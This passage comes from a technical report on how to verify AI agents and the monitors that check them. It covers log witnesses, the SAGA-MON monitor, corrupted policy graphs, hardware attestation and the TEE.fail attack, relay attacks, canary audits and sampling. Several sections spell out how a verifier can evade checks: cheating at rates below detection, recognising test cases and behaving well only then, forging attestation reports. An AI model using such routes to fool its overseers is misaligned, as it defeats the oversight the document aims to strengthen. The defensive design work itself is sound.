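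Witness services for other kinds of log exist, but many are still in trials. According to Transparency.dev, Google has a witness for staging, the last stage before live use, and is still preparing the production version. IPng's *Certificate Transparency* describes an independent operator whose staging witness has handled 50,000 logs in load tests and whose production witness is under construction. The number of devices can also overstate how independent witnesses are. Custodians around the world hold 15 of the ArmoredWitness devices that Transparency.dev describes, but TrustFabric operates the whole network, so a relying party that wants independent organisations should count them as one.

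With an AI agent's log, unlike a certificate log, the company running the agent usually both writes the entries and keeps the log. IETF's draft specification *CLL* (2026) assumes this arrangement and relies on outside witnesses to compare the log's checkpoints.

### Comparing two independent records

Witnesses ensure that everyone receives the same log, but an event left out of that log will be missing from every copy. To detect the omission, a verifier needs a second record from a component that the attacker doesn't control.

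SAGA-MON, the monitor that Laws and colleagues designed for SAGA's Provider, applies this idea by comparing the Provider's network traffic with the changes in its database. Each request carries a unique identifier that also marks the resulting change. The monitor goes through both records in order and keeps its own reconstruction of what the database should contain. It applies three rules:

1. Every successful request must match exactly one database change within a time window, and the change must be the one that the request called for.
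2. Every database change must match exactly one request within the window.
3. Every response must fit the reconstructed state of the database just before the request.

The first rule catches a Provider that confirms an order to revoke an agent but doesn't carry it out. The second catches database changes that no client requested. The third covers decisions about contact. If the Provider allowed a contact, the policy must have permitted it, the agent must have had allowance left, and a one-time key must have been available. If the Provider refused, at least one of these conditions must have failed. The monitor can therefore detect both masking and fabrication.

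The window is necessary because a change takes time to reach the database and the monitor. Laws and colleagues assume that these delays follow a log-normal distribution, in which most are short and a few are much longer. They set the window, W, as:

W = F⁻¹(1 − ε; μ, σ)

F is the cumulative distribution of the delays, μ and σ describe their average and spread, and ε is the share of honest requests that the operator is willing to flag by mistake. Only a fraction ε of honest changes take longer than W. Suppose the median delay is 40 milliseconds and the logarithm of the delay has a standard deviation of 0.2. A false alarm rate of one in a thousand then requires a window of about 74 milliseconds, and one in a million requires about 104. At 10,000 requests an hour, the shorter window produces ten false alarms an hour and the longer one produces about one every four days. However, a longer window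 also gives an attack more time to do harm.

Laws and colleagues chose 100 milliseconds, long enough to remove almost all false alarms when the Provider's software is on the east coast of the United States and its database is on the west coast. They then ran a corrupted version of the controller, the part of the Provider that handles requests and makes decisions. It altered or suppressed messages at random. In a 60-second test, SAGA-MON detected every injected attack, with a brief delay.

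The test covered a corrupted controller but not a corrupted database. It also left out the attack in which the Provider skips the identity check on a new user. That attack might well pass all three rules, because the request and the new database entry would match.

SAGA-MON needs an honest monitor, complete traffic records and an accurate view of the database, and the attacker must control only a minority of the copies of each component. Laws and colleagues suggest ways to make the traffic records and the view of the database harder to falsify. A trusted proxy can record messages before they reach the Provider's code, or the monitor can decrypt network traffic with keys that the Provider has to hand over. If the Provider supplies false keys, the monitor can't read the traffic and treats that as a sign of compromise. The monitor can also read the database's files directly from the disk, which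 bypasses any malicious code that answers queries, although the test used ordinary queries for simplicity.

None of this protects against a dishonest monitor. SAGA-MON is run by the cloud operator, so it suits an operator worried about intruders in the Provider's software. It gives much less assurance to a customer who suspects the operator, unless the traffic record comes from a device the operator can't alter, such as a network tap run by another party.

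The same comparison would work for the agent that opened the patient database. The agent's log lists its tool calls, and the database keeps its own list of accesses. An access without a matching tool call suggests that an entry was left out of the agent's log or deleted from it. But if one administrator can edit both lists, they can remove the access from both, and the comparison won't show a mismatch.

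### When the rules are wrong

Accurate records don't help if someone has tampered with the rules or reference data, as in the earlier example of adding the patient database to the permitted files. Langner concludes, with some uncertainty, that Stuxnet also corrupted reference data by overwriting the calibration data that pressure controllers used to interpret their sensors. The controllers then treated any signal as normal pressure and never opened the exhaust valves.

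Changing one word in a policy can make a monitor allow actions it should block. The policy for a shopping agent that Kahani and colleagues tested assigns the tool for marketing emails to the purpose "marketing", which requires the customer's consent. If someone changed that word to "support", which doesn't, the monitor would let the emails through without consent unless the request itself mentioned marketing.

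Designers can protect rules in much the same way as records. They can put each approved version in a witnessed log and include the hash of the rules in every verdict, so that a relying party can tell whether a verifier used the approved version. This exposes later changes to the rules and operators who give different verifiers different rules. It doesn't help if the approved version was wrong from the start.

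In *Who Verifies the Graph?*, Rovai (2026) measured how much damage one such error can do in CIVeX, Rovai's earlier system for checking whether an agent's proposed action would have the effect the agent expects. Past data can be misleading about an action's effect. For example, if staff mostly offered discounts to customers who were about to leave, the data may suggest that discounts drive customers away. CIVeX therefore relies on a graph in which arrows show what influences what, and a two-headed arrow marks a hidden common cause.

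If the graph shows no hidden cause, CIVeX estimates the action's effect, with a 95 percent confidence interval, from 500 rows of past data. It approves the action if the lower end of the interval is at least zero and rejects it otherwise. In both cases it issues a certificate with its reasoning. If the graph shows a hidden cause, CIVeX runs a randomised experiment if it can and abstains if it can't. An experiment was possible for about 71 percent of actions.

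Rovai corrupted only the graph and simulated 1,050 actions for each setting. With the correct graph, CIVeX approved no harmful actions. When Rovai removed one two-headed arrow, harmful actions that CIVeX approved made up 15.3 percent of all actions and 91 percent of its approvals. In a separate set of simulations, reversing one arrow raised the share of wrongly approved actions to 48.9 percent, and CIVeX approved no beneficial actions. Every certificate was internally valid because the reasoning followed from the graph.

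The damage from the missing arrow depended on how strong the hidden cause was. When the cause was weak, the omission did no harm and even avoided some experiments. When the cause was stronger than in the main test, every action that CIVeX approved was harmful, and the certificates did not show which case applied.

Rovai proposes testing each approval against a randomised experiment, and calls this attestation, although it involves no signed statement from hardware. If the interval from the experiment doesn't overlap with the one in the certificate, the graph is wrong for that action. The system can then refuse the action or decide again from the experimental data. On a correct graph, the test raised 2 false alarms in 555 approvals. On the corrupted graphs, it detected every harmful approval, and refusing whatever failed the test or couldn't be tested reduced wrongful approvals to zero. When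 Rovai let untestable actions through, harmful approvals returned, at 4.3 percent of all actions.

Deciding again from the experimental data may not fix an error if the system still uses the corrupted graph. When an arrow in the graph was reversed, a new decision that used the graph repeated the original error. The new decision was safe only when the system ignored the graph and compared the experimental results directly.

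The defence did almost nothing to reduce wrongful refusals. With the arrow missing, CIVeX rejected 539 of the 555 beneficial actions at the first step, so a test applied only to approvals never examined them. To recover these actions, the system also has to run experiments on the actions it refuses.

| Graph and defence | Experiments per 1,050 actions | Harmful actions approved, as a share of all actions | Beneficial actions never carried out |
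|---|---|---|---|
| Correct graph | 741 | 0% | 28.1% |
| Missing arrow, no defence | 0 | 15.3% | 97.1% |
| Missing arrow, test approvals | 127 | 0% | 98.0% |
| Also audit half of refusals | 451 | 0% | 59.3% |
| Also audit all refusals | 741 | 0% | 28.1% |

Preventing the harmful approvals took 127 experiments, and recovering the beneficial actions took 614 more. Recovery took more experiments because CIVeX refused 873 actions, 334 of them correctly, and the auditor can't tell beforehand which refusals were correct. The total would also have been 741 with the correct graph, so the missing arrow didn't reduce the number of experiments. The remaining 28.1 percent are beneficial actions for which no experiment was available.

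An operator who tracks only harmful approvals could easily miss wrongful refusals. A harmful action may cause visible damage later, but a wrongly refused one leaves no outcome to investigate. An attacker could therefore stop a rival's agent from working by corrupting its graph, without damaging the agent's safety record.

Rovai tested one verifier on simulated data and edited the graph directly, so the figures don't show how often such errors occur or how hard they are to introduce. The defence also needs a safe experiment that uses few resources for each action, so it can't cover irreversible actions such as deleting records or sending money, where a wrong approval may do the most damage.

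## Using hardware to show that a verifier runs the right code

A verdict can include the hash of the approved rules even if the program that issued it never read them. Anyone who controls the machine can replace the checker with a program that always answers "compliant" and copies the expected hash into each answer. The relying party therefore needs to know which program produced the verdict. Remote attestation identifies that program in a report that the processor signs, so the relying party doesn't have to rely on the operator's claim.

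Suppose a regulator has approved a checker program for the computing centre whose agents work near restricted patient records. The centre runs the checker on its own server, which the regulator never sees.

### How attestation works

The administrator of an ordinary server can read and change everything on it. Many servers run several virtual machines, which behave like separate computers, and the software that manages them (the hypervisor) has full access to them all. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of the processor meant to protect code and data even from the machine's operator. Current server chips can protect a whole virtual machine this way, using features called TDX on Intel chips and SEV-SNP on AMD chips.

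*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains that the AMD chip encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor never has, and detects the hypervisor's attempts to alter that memory. A small security processor on the same chip starts before the main cores, manages the keys and signs the attestation reports.

In the regulator's case, the check could go like this:

1. The regulator builds the approved checker from its source code and works out the hash that the chip should report for it.
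2. The centre starts the checker in a protected virtual machine. As the software loads, the chip hashes it. This hash is the measurement.
3. The regulator sends a challenge, which is a random number it has never used before.
4. The checker creates a pair of keys for signing its verdicts. It hashes the public key together with the challenge and passes the result to the chip.
5. The chip puts the measurement, the value from step 4 and the version of its own security software into a report, and signs the report with its attestation key.
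6. The regulator checks the signature, then follows a chain of certificates from the attestation key to the chip maker's root key, which it already has.
7. The regulator compares the measurement with the expected hash, recomputes the value from step 4, and checks that the settings and software versions are acceptable.

If everything matches, the regulator accepts verdicts signed with the checker's key. The challenge stops the centre from reusing last month's report, and the value from step 4 connects the verdicts to the program the chip measured.

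On AMD chips, the attestation key comes from secrets that AMD sets in the chip's fuses during manufacture. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) describes an extra link in Intel's chain. One protected program creates the attestation key and signs the report. A second protected program signs that key with a certification key specific to the processor, for which Intel issues a certificate. Anyone who steals the certification key can therefore certify their own attestation keys.

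A checker that uses a language model will probably also need a graphics processor (GPU). *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the relying party checks both Intel's report and one from the Nvidia GPU. The links between the two processors are encrypted, and the GPU releases its session keys only after the chain of reports passes verification.

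The launch measurement may miss files that the checker opens later, such as its rules or its language model. Intel provides four extra registers for recording what loads after launch, but Rezabek and colleagues note that AMD's measurement covers only the launch. A designer can still cover the rules and the model by putting their hashes in the initial software and having the checker refuse any file that doesn't match.

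### What a valid report establishes

If the signing keys are still secret, a valid report shows which code the chip loaded, what kind of chip it was and which version of the security software it had, but nothing else.

| Question | Does the report answer it? | What else the relying party needs |
|---|---|---|
| Did the chip load the approved program? | Yes, if the keys are secret | The correct expected hash |
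| Is the program correct? | No | Code review and tests |
| Has anyone exploited a bug in it since it started? | No | Restarts from a clean copy, and few ways to send it input |
| Was the evidence it read true? | No | A second, independent record |
| Was the verdict sound? | No | Test cases with known answers |
| Who can physically reach the machine? | No | A location check or a list of approved chips |
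| Will the machine keep answering? | No | A rule for what to do when it falls silent |

Asad and colleagues write that a measurement is "identity, not behavior". If the approved software has a back door, the chip will report its hash accurately and the check will pass. The check will also pass if the collector that feeds the checker has left out the access to the patient database. The centre could run the collector in a TEE too, but somebody would still have to check what feeds the collector.

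In the voting rules, f is the number of verifiers an attacker controls, and e is the number of honest verifiers that make the same mistake. Attestation can lower f, because an administrator's password is no longer enough to change the code. It doesn't lower e. If the honest verifiers all run one language model, matching measurements only confirm that they are copies, which can still make the same mistake.

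The expected hash can also be hard to obtain. Some clouds run the provider's own software between the virtual machine and the hypervisor, and outsiders can compute its expected hash only if they can build it from public source code. Rezabek and colleagues note that this was not possible on Microsoft's Azure before the company adopted an open version.

Whatever the attestation report contains, the relying party still has to trust the chip maker and whoever houses the machine. Asad and colleagues point out that in a cloud, the same company usually runs the hypervisor and houses the hardware, so a design meant to remove the need to trust the company's hypervisor still requires trusting the company with the hardware.

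### TEE.fail

Hardware proof that a verifier runs the right code depends heavily on trusting whoever has the machine. In October 2025, *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, recovered a certification key from an Intel server without breaking the cipher, by observing the encrypted traffic between the server's processor and its memory. Server chips encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted output under a given key. Someone watching the traffic can tell when a value recurs without being able to read it, and the pattern of recurrences during a calculation that uses a secret can reveal the secret.

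An earlier estimate had put the cost of the equipment for observing memory traffic at about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues spent under $1,000.

*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) reports that Intel's older chips for personal computers resisted this kind of attack because their encrypted output changed with every write. Intel gave up that property on servers to protect up to 1 terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel can't fix current processors with an update, and they expect this kind of attack to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

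With the stolen key, the researchers could sign an attestation report for any software on any computer, even one without a TEE. The forged reports passed at Intel's fully trusted level, "UpToDate". That label means a machine has the latest security fixes. The machine the key came from had them, but no fix existed for this attack.

The GPU's report didn't help, because Nvidia's reports were not bound to a particular virtual machine. The researchers presented a report from another computer as their own. They ran a chat interface for a language model without any TEE protection, and it still passed Nvidia's attestation.

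AMD's newest chips hide even the encrypted contents of memory from the hypervisor, but someone observing the physical connection to memory can still see them. On these chips, Chuang and colleagues recovered signing keys from software running inside a protected virtual machine. Stealing the key a verifier uses to sign its verdicts could be as damaging as stealing the attestation key. The attestation report already certifies the verifier's key, so the attacker can sign false verdicts without forging a report.

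Another of the attacks exploited a shared key. Secret, a blockchain network with a market value of $57 million, kept the same master key in the TEE of every node, so the researchers obtained the key to the whole network by attacking a single node. A group of verifiers should therefore not hold copies of one signing key. If each verifier has its own share under a threshold signature, physical access to one machine exposes only one share.

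### Out of scope for the vendors

Intel and AMD do not regard TEE.fail as a flaw in their products. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. It lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 as the server processors that the new work covers. AMD plans no mitigation for the same reason (*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025). In separate guidance, Intel advises relying parties to understand how well the machines they trust are physically protected.

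Chuang and colleagues reply that many customers use TEEs precisely so that they don't have to trust the operator. Some blockchain networks let a computer anywhere join if it presents a valid attestation. The researchers tested one such use, BuilderNet, which helps assemble blocks of transactions for Ethereum and handles millions of dollars a month. They showed that a dishonest operator could extract BuilderNet's secrets and trade ahead of its users without being detected.

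The vendors are right that they never promised protection against physical attacks. Asad and colleagues, who work with the technology, read the attacks as confirming that physical access belongs outside the threat model. But a relying party can't tell from the attestation report whether its own case falls inside that model, because the report identifies the chip and the code but not whose building the chip is in.

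This is close to the worst case for the regulator, because the centre could recover a key from a server on its own premises and then run a false checker on an ordinary computer. The forged report would contain the approved measurement, the regulator's fresh challenge and a verdict key that the centre controls, so every step of the check would succeed. Repeating the check every hour wouldn't help, because the centre could answer each new challenge the same way.

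In the earlier example, a company could save $2 million by hiding a data leak, far more than the $1,000 the equipment costs. Finding someone who has the skill to use it and can be trusted to keep quiet may be the larger obstacle. Attestation is still useful against network intruders and remote administrators, since neither can attach anything to the machine.

An outsider can exploit the same weakness if the regulator accepts any genuine chip. A rival could buy a server, take its time extracting the key, and then pose as the centre's verifier to report a violation that never happened. To prevent this, the regulator has to know in advance which machine the centre's verifier is supposed to run on.

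### Connections that end at the wrong machine

Even if every key stays secret, a relying party can be talking to the wrong machine. Most secure internet connections use TLS, a protocol in which the server proves its name with a certificate and both sides agree on encryption keys. Attested TLS adds an attestation report to show that the other end of the connection is inside a trusted execution environment (TEE).

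In *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026) analysed two such protocols, Intel's RA-TLS and a draft internet standard. Both send the attestation evidence in place of the usual certificate. The client learns what code the server runs but not which server it is, so an attacker can divert the connection to another machine running the same code. If the centre kept one copy of the checker in a guarded data centre and an identical copy in its basement, a regulator trying to connect to the first could reach the second instead, and the report would look the same.

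SC Media UK's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw*, a summary of an article in The Register, conflates this finding with a separate one about relay attacks. In a relay attack, the client accepts an attestation report from one machine while connected to another. Sardar (2026) illustrates the simplest version with an AI agent. The relying party sends its random number to the attacker, who forwards it to a genuine agent and passes the agent's report back.

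To prevent relaying, designers include something specific to the connection in the report, such as the client's random number or the server's public key. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) uses a formal verification tool to analyse seven ways of doing this while the connection is being set up, and finds that none of them prevents relay attacks. The flaw has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10 in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. TEE.fail has no entry there, so an operator who tracks only that catalogue would miss it.

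The relay problem is more serious if keys can leak easily. If the report includes the server's public key, the attacker also needs the matching private key. Sakurai argues that extracting the private key from a sound TEE takes a physical attack. Sardar and colleagues argue that the flaw matters even without physical access, because an attacker may be able to guess a key that the machine generated from poor random numbers. They cite AMD processors that sometimes returned insufficiently random values while signalling success, but acknowledge that this doesn't prove that any particular attested TLS product is broken. The dispute matters little to the regulator, because the centre has physical access anyway, but it matters more to a hospital that rents its verifier from a reputable cloud.

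Sardar and colleagues recommend requesting the report after the connection is established and binding it to a secret that only the two ends share. Privasys, one of the affected suppliers, archived its old method and switched to this one in September 2026. Edgeless Systems' Contrast and Meta's AI system were still vulnerable at that time, according to the researchers' analysis. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) instead proposes attesting that the server's contribution to the current connection's keys came from inside the TEE. This method also keeps the ordinary check of the server's name, so the client learns both which service it has reached and what protects it.

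A verification system depends less on the connection if the checker signs each verdict together with the task and the challenge. Someone relaying the messages could then read or delay the verdict but couldn't change it. The records that the regulator sends for checking would still be exposed.

### Proving where the machine is

Proof of Cloud, a design by Rezabek and colleagues, adds evidence that a protected virtual machine is in a known data centre. It uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component separate from the TEE. The TPM records and signs hashes of the software a server starts with. The cloud provider issues a certificate for the permanent key of each TPM in its buildings, so a signed TPM report indicates that the machine belongs to that provider.

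A verifier that asks for the two reports separately can be fooled. In what Rezabek and colleagues call a mix-and-match attack, a dishonest operator runs the virtual machine on a local server and forwards the TPM request to an honest server in the cloud. The verifier receives two genuine reports with the right challenge, but they come from different machines.

The design ties the reports together in two ways. First, some of the TPM's records cover the same software as the registers in Intel's report, so the verifier can compare them and catch a careless relay. Second, for customers who rent a whole server, the server locks a TPM signing key to the exact host software that started, and the protected virtual machine includes a hash of that key in its own attestation report. A TPM report signed with any other key then fails. The virtual machine can do the comparison itself and pass on only a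 yes or no, so the verifier doesn't learn details of the provider's systems.

On an ordinary rented virtual machine, the provider runs the TPM in software and issues its certificate. Rezabek and colleagues accept that the guarantee is weaker there because it depends on the provider's conduct. They argue for trusting providers because a cloud company that tampered with its own servers would lose more in reputation and future business than it could gain.

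That argument is reasonable for a hospital that rents servers from a large cloud company. It fails if the subject owns the data centre. For example, a cloud company that verifies its own AI agents on its own servers would be vouching for itself.

The security proof also assumes that the attacker can't forge the processor's signature, but TEE.fail made such forgery possible. An attacker who extracted a key from their own server could rent an uncompromised cloud machine, collect its TPM report and forge a matching processor report. The location check would then probably pass unless the verifier also checked which chip the processor report came from.

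### Lists of approved chips

Every major TEE design gives each processor a unique identifier, and the maker's certificates or the report link that identifier to the signing key. A relying party with a list of acceptable identifiers can reject reports from any other processor. This blocks the simplest use of a stolen key, because the key's certificate identifies the chip it came from.

The schemes that Sakurai compares differ mainly in who may vouch for a chip.

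| Scheme | Who vouches | Chips covered |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's provider keys (VLEK) | Cloud companies registered with AMD | AMD |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | Any owner | Intel |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation | Intel, AMD and Arm |

Sakurai's own design, TEE Anchor, has an organisation sign a certificate for each chip it manages. The verifier checks that the identifier in that certificate matches the one in the attestation report. This extra check took about 5 milliseconds on Intel hardware. Sakurai tested the Arm version only in an emulator because no production hardware was available. A TPM report takes roughly 300 to 550 milliseconds. Either delay would matter little for a verifier that attests once an hour.

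Sakurai argues that the list also makes a diverted connection harmless, because the connection can then only reach another machine that the same organisation guards. That is true for stolen keys, but the list wouldn't help a regulator who wanted the live checker and instead reached a test copy with the same code but different records.

All of this depends on who signs the list. A list signed by the computing centre shows only that the checker runs on one of the centre's machines, which is what worried the regulator in the first place. The regulator could instead inspect and seal the server and sign for its chip, or accept only chips that an independent data centre has signed for. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of separate organisations, keeps a shared register of chips and their locations for participants who don't trust one another. Adding a machine requires a majority vote and evidence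 such as a physical visit or a tamper-evident tag. Sakurai considers this too much work for a single organisation, but it suits cases where the machine's owner has a motive to lie.

The signer must also be able to revoke a chip quickly. Revocation raises other problems, which belong under alarm handling.

### Bound reports, guards and a second vendor

Binding the GPU's report to the processor's report would stop an operator from combining reports from different computers. Chantasantitam and colleagues have the protected virtual machine fetch a signed token from its GPU to confirm the configuration. A stronger version would also have the GPU sign an identifier for the virtual machine it is serving, so that the token couldn't be used with a different virtual machine. Binding the reports helps only if the processor's report is genuine. An operator with a stolen processor key could forge that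 report, attach a real GPU to an unprotected machine, and obtain a token that matches the forgery.

Physical guarding addresses the attack directly, because the attack requires a device attached to the server. An inspector can look for the device, and a seal can show that someone has opened the case. But a key recovered before the inspection still works after the operator has removed the device, so finding no device in June doesn't show that the key was safe in May. Guarding therefore has to begin before the machine creates the keys it will use. Sakurai suggests resetting the platform's identity when the machine enters the guarded site. Intel supports such resets on some machines.

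Using chips from two vendors protects against a flaw in one vendor's firmware or the theft of its root keys. Asad and colleagues cite one such failure, in which researchers extracted the secret behind the attestation keys on AMD's first generation of SEV-SNP chips and could then forge attestation reports. A second vendor gives much less protection against a subject with physical access, since Chuang and colleagues used the same method to attack both Intel and AMD machines.

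Moving some of the verifiers out of the subject's control is more effective. With five verifiers and a threshold of three, at most two should be in buildings that the subject controls. When the question is whether the subject cheated, the designer should count those two as corrupted from the start, whatever their attestation reports contain. The designer can still count them as honest against an outside intruder. If the parties can't agree on any neutral site or chip maker, they need a design that trusts no vendor's chips.

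### The cryptography announcement of December 2026

Every defence described so far relies on digital signatures. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly disclosed that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies did not name the algorithms or reveal their methods. They consider the weaknesses no immediate threat to the public and unrelated to the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards institute, which are meant to resist future quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027.

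AMD signs its attestation reports with ECDSA P-384, an older method outside the post-quantum standards, so the assurance about those standards doesn't cover it. The announcement doesn't show that ECDSA is weak, however. The advice to switch suggests that the problem is in an older public-key method, possibly one that attestation doesn't use. A relying party has no reason to reject today's reports because of the announcement, but it can't assume that they will stay reliable for the life of the server.

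If the weakness did affect the signatures on attestation reports, an attacker who learned to exploit it would no longer need physical access to a chip. They might forge a report that names a chip on the approved list, or forge the maker's certificate for that chip. Location certificates and TPM reports could be forged in the same way if they used the same algorithm. An organisation could sign its list of approved chips with a post-quantum method now, but the chips would still sign their own reports with the old one.

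Old reports would lose their value too, because a forger could produce one with any date. A relying party can prepare for this by putting each report's hash in a witnessed log when the report arrives and keeping its own copy of the checkpoint. That copy would still show that the report existed at that time, as long as the hash function was sound.

*NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that on December 2 the US National Security Agency told operators of sensitive government systems to list the public-key algorithms they use and to prioritise equipment they can't patch. A designer should ask the chip maker whether an update can change the attestation signature or whether that requires new processors. MITRE's *Continuous Remote Attestation Framework* (2026), a draft for public comment, has included post-quantum requirements since April.

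The new standards may need replacing too. Otto also reports that Anthropic had published research earlier the same week that weakens the mathematics behind two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, but doesn't break them in practice. Anthropic says this work is unrelated to the weaknesses in the joint statement. The designer chooses the software for verdicts and chip lists, and could require both an old and a new signature on them, so that an attacker would have to break two different methods. The chip's own report will have only the signature that its maker built in.

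## Checking the verifiers' own work

Even a genuine attestation report doesn't show that a verifier's verdicts are right, so a relying party also has to test the verdicts. It can plant cases whose answers it knows, repeat some of the verifier's work, or demand a proof with each verdict.

### Planted cases

A canary check is a planted test case with a known right answer. SAGA-AUD, the version of SAGA in which users test the central Provider, has four of them. The auditor acts as an ordinary user and does the following:

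1. Tries to register a new user with invalid credentials. The Provider should refuse.
2. Registers an agent, revokes it, and then tries to reach it. The attempt should fail.
3. Registers two agents whose policies forbid them to talk, and asks for contact. The Provider should refuse.
4. Registers two agents whose policies let them talk, and asks for contact. The Provider should allow it.

The fourth case catches a Provider that blocks compliant agents, and the others catch one that allows what it should block. The invalid registration is especially useful because SAGA-MON might miss a Provider that skips the identity check. The auditor needs no special access, so users who distrust the Provider can run the tests themselves. A failed test doesn't always show whether the decision software or the database is at fault, and Laws and colleagues note that someone then has to investigate further.

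How quickly the tests catch a dishonest Provider depends on how often it cheats. Let α be the probability that it cheats on any given request, and q the probability that a check reveals the cheating when it happens. One check then catches the Provider with probability αq. If the auditor runs m independent checks in each cycle, they all miss with probability (1 − αq)ᵐ, so the chance of at least one detection per cycle is:

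s = 1 − (1 − αq)ᵐ

With a chance of s per cycle, the first detection takes 1/s cycles on average, just as a one-in-four chance takes four tries on average. If each cycle lasts δ seconds, the expected time to detection is:

δ / (1 − (1 − αq)ᵐ)

The table uses four checks every 15 seconds and assumes that a check always reveals cheating (q = 1).

| Share of requests on which the Provider cheats | Chance of detection per cycle | Average time to detection | Time needed for a 99% chance |
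|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 76% | 20 seconds | 1 minute |
| 1% | 3.9% | 6 minutes | 29 minutes |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 1 hour | 5 hours |
| One in a million | 0.0004% | 43 days | 200 days |

The last column matters because the average can be misleading. A Provider that cheats on 1 percent of requests lasts six minutes on average, but it has more than a one-in-three chance of lasting longer.

An attacker can do the same calculation. To keep the chance of detection over one minute to at most 10 percent, the Provider can cheat on no more than about 0.7 percent of requests. On a service that handles 1,000 requests a minute, that still allows six forbidden contacts.

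The formula also assumes that the Provider cheats equally often on all four kinds of request. If it lies only about revocations, three of the four checks are useless. Detection then takes 50 seconds on average if the Provider ignores 30 percent of revocations, and 25 minutes if it ignores 1 percent.

### When the verifier can recognise the test

None of these figures hold if the Provider can tell auditors from ordinary users, because it can then behave well whenever an auditor is testing it. Laws and colleagues therefore want auditors to use the same software and public interfaces as everyone else, connect from similar networks, and hold no special credentials. Auditors should also vary the timing and order of their requests and hide among many similar users.

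This is hard to do at the rate in the example. The four cases create five new agents per cycle, or about 29,000 a day. A single account registering agents at that rate would stand out, so the auditors would have to spread the registrations across many accounts. SAGA allows each person only one account, so the auditors would need a large group of real people willing to take part. Testing less often makes the auditors less conspicuous but proportionally increases the time to detection.

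To test a checker that reads agents' logs, an auditor can take a genuine log and change one detail, such as replacing a permitted file with one from a restricted patient database. The auditor then knows the right answer, and the rest of the log still looks authentic. A wholly invented log may be too short or too tidy to pass as real.

Even perfectly disguised test agents can't expose a verifier that lies only about one other agent. If a corrupted Provider breaks the rules for one favoured agent and treats all others correctly, it passes every test that the auditors run on their own agents. For those tests, α is zero and the expected time to detection is infinite.

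A chosen subject that is harmed by false refusals can discover them by running the tests on its own agents, but one that benefits from the verifier's lies has no reason to test. A relying party that suspects masking therefore has to plant violations among that subject's work. For example, a regulator could require the computing centre to let an inspector trigger a forbidden access from inside an ordinary job, though the centre's staff might warn whoever runs the verifier about the test.

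### Re-checking a random sample

Rechecking real verdicts avoids the need to disguise test cases, because there are no planted cases for the verifier to recognise. The verifier signs all its verdicts for the day, the relying party picks some at random, and an independent reviewer re-examines the same evidence. The verifier must sign before anyone chooses the sample, and must not be able to influence the choice. Otherwise it could answer honestly only in the cases it expects to be rechecked.

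Suppose a fraction p of the verdicts are false. One randomly chosen verdict is sound with probability 1 − p, and all n verdicts in the sample are sound with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that the sample contains at least one false verdict is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the relying party re-checks 3,000 verdicts chosen at random and finds nothing wrong, it can rule out a false-report rate above 0.1 percent at 95 percent confidence. The number of checks needed doesn't grow with the total number of verdicts, so 3,000 are enough for a million verdicts or a billion. Designs for treaties between rival states also rely on this property.

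| Verdicts re-checked, all sound | False-report rate ruled out at 95% confidence | Chance of finding one false verdict among a million |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Above 3% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | Above 0.3% | 0.1% |
| 3,000 | Above 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | Above 0.03% | 1% |

The last column shows why a clean sample is weak evidence against a single grave violation. If the agent copied the patient database once and the verifier gave one false verdict about it, checking 3,000 of a million verdicts would miss that false verdict 99.7 percent of the time. A rate of 0.1 percent also allows 1,000 false verdicts in a million, and a million in a billion. Sampling suits rules where harm builds up through repeated violations, such as a limit on how much computing power a company may use.

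Uniform sampling also fails to deter a single lie by a company with much to gain from it. In the earlier example, a company could save $2 million by hiding a data leak. With a 0.3 percent chance of detection, the penalty would have to exceed about $670 million for the expected loss to outweigh the gain.

A better plan is to re-check a larger share of the verdicts where an error could do more harm. If 2,000 of the million verdicts concern restricted databases, the relying party can re-check all of those and a small random sample of the rest. This works only if the subject can't disguise a serious case as a routine one, so the list of database accesses should come from the database's own records rather than the agent's log.

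### Re-running AI work

So far, we have assumed that a re-check always gives the right answer. But when a language model did the original work, repeating it honestly may give a different result, because models usually choose each word partly at random. The supplier may also update the model without changing its name, and a web search may return different pages an hour later.

A model's answers can differ between runs even when the random choices are fixed. Computers round the results of most calculations, so the order of operations can change the result. In a common number format, adding 1 to 10,000,000,000,000,000 leaves it unchanged, because the format has no room for the extra digit. Subtracting the large number then gives 0, but subtracting it before adding the 1 gives 1. Graphics processors add up thousands of numbers in an order that depends on the software and on how many requests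 they handle together. A tiny rounding difference can change one word of the answer, and the model then bases every later word on the changed one.

A verifier that required identical answers would flag honest operators as dishonest. Verifiers therefore need a way to measure the difference between two answers and a threshold for how much to accept. A dishonest operator can also use that tolerance to alter answers undetected, as long as the difference stays within the threshold.

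Alimoğlu (2026), in *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification*, studied verification when the machine that does the work also records it and may lie. The machine publishes hashes of its input, output and settings, along with the rule for judging a challenge. A challenger re-runs the task several times and accepts the recorded answer if its median distance from the new answers is within a set threshold.

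In the main task, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 answered general-knowledge questions. A small program converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and the distance between two lists was close to 0 when the answers were similar. Alimoğlu chose a distance threshold of 0.608 using the answers to 15 questions and tested it on the answers to 15 others. The threshold accepted 44 of 45 pairs of honest answers to the same question and rejected 104 of 105 pairs of answers to different questions.

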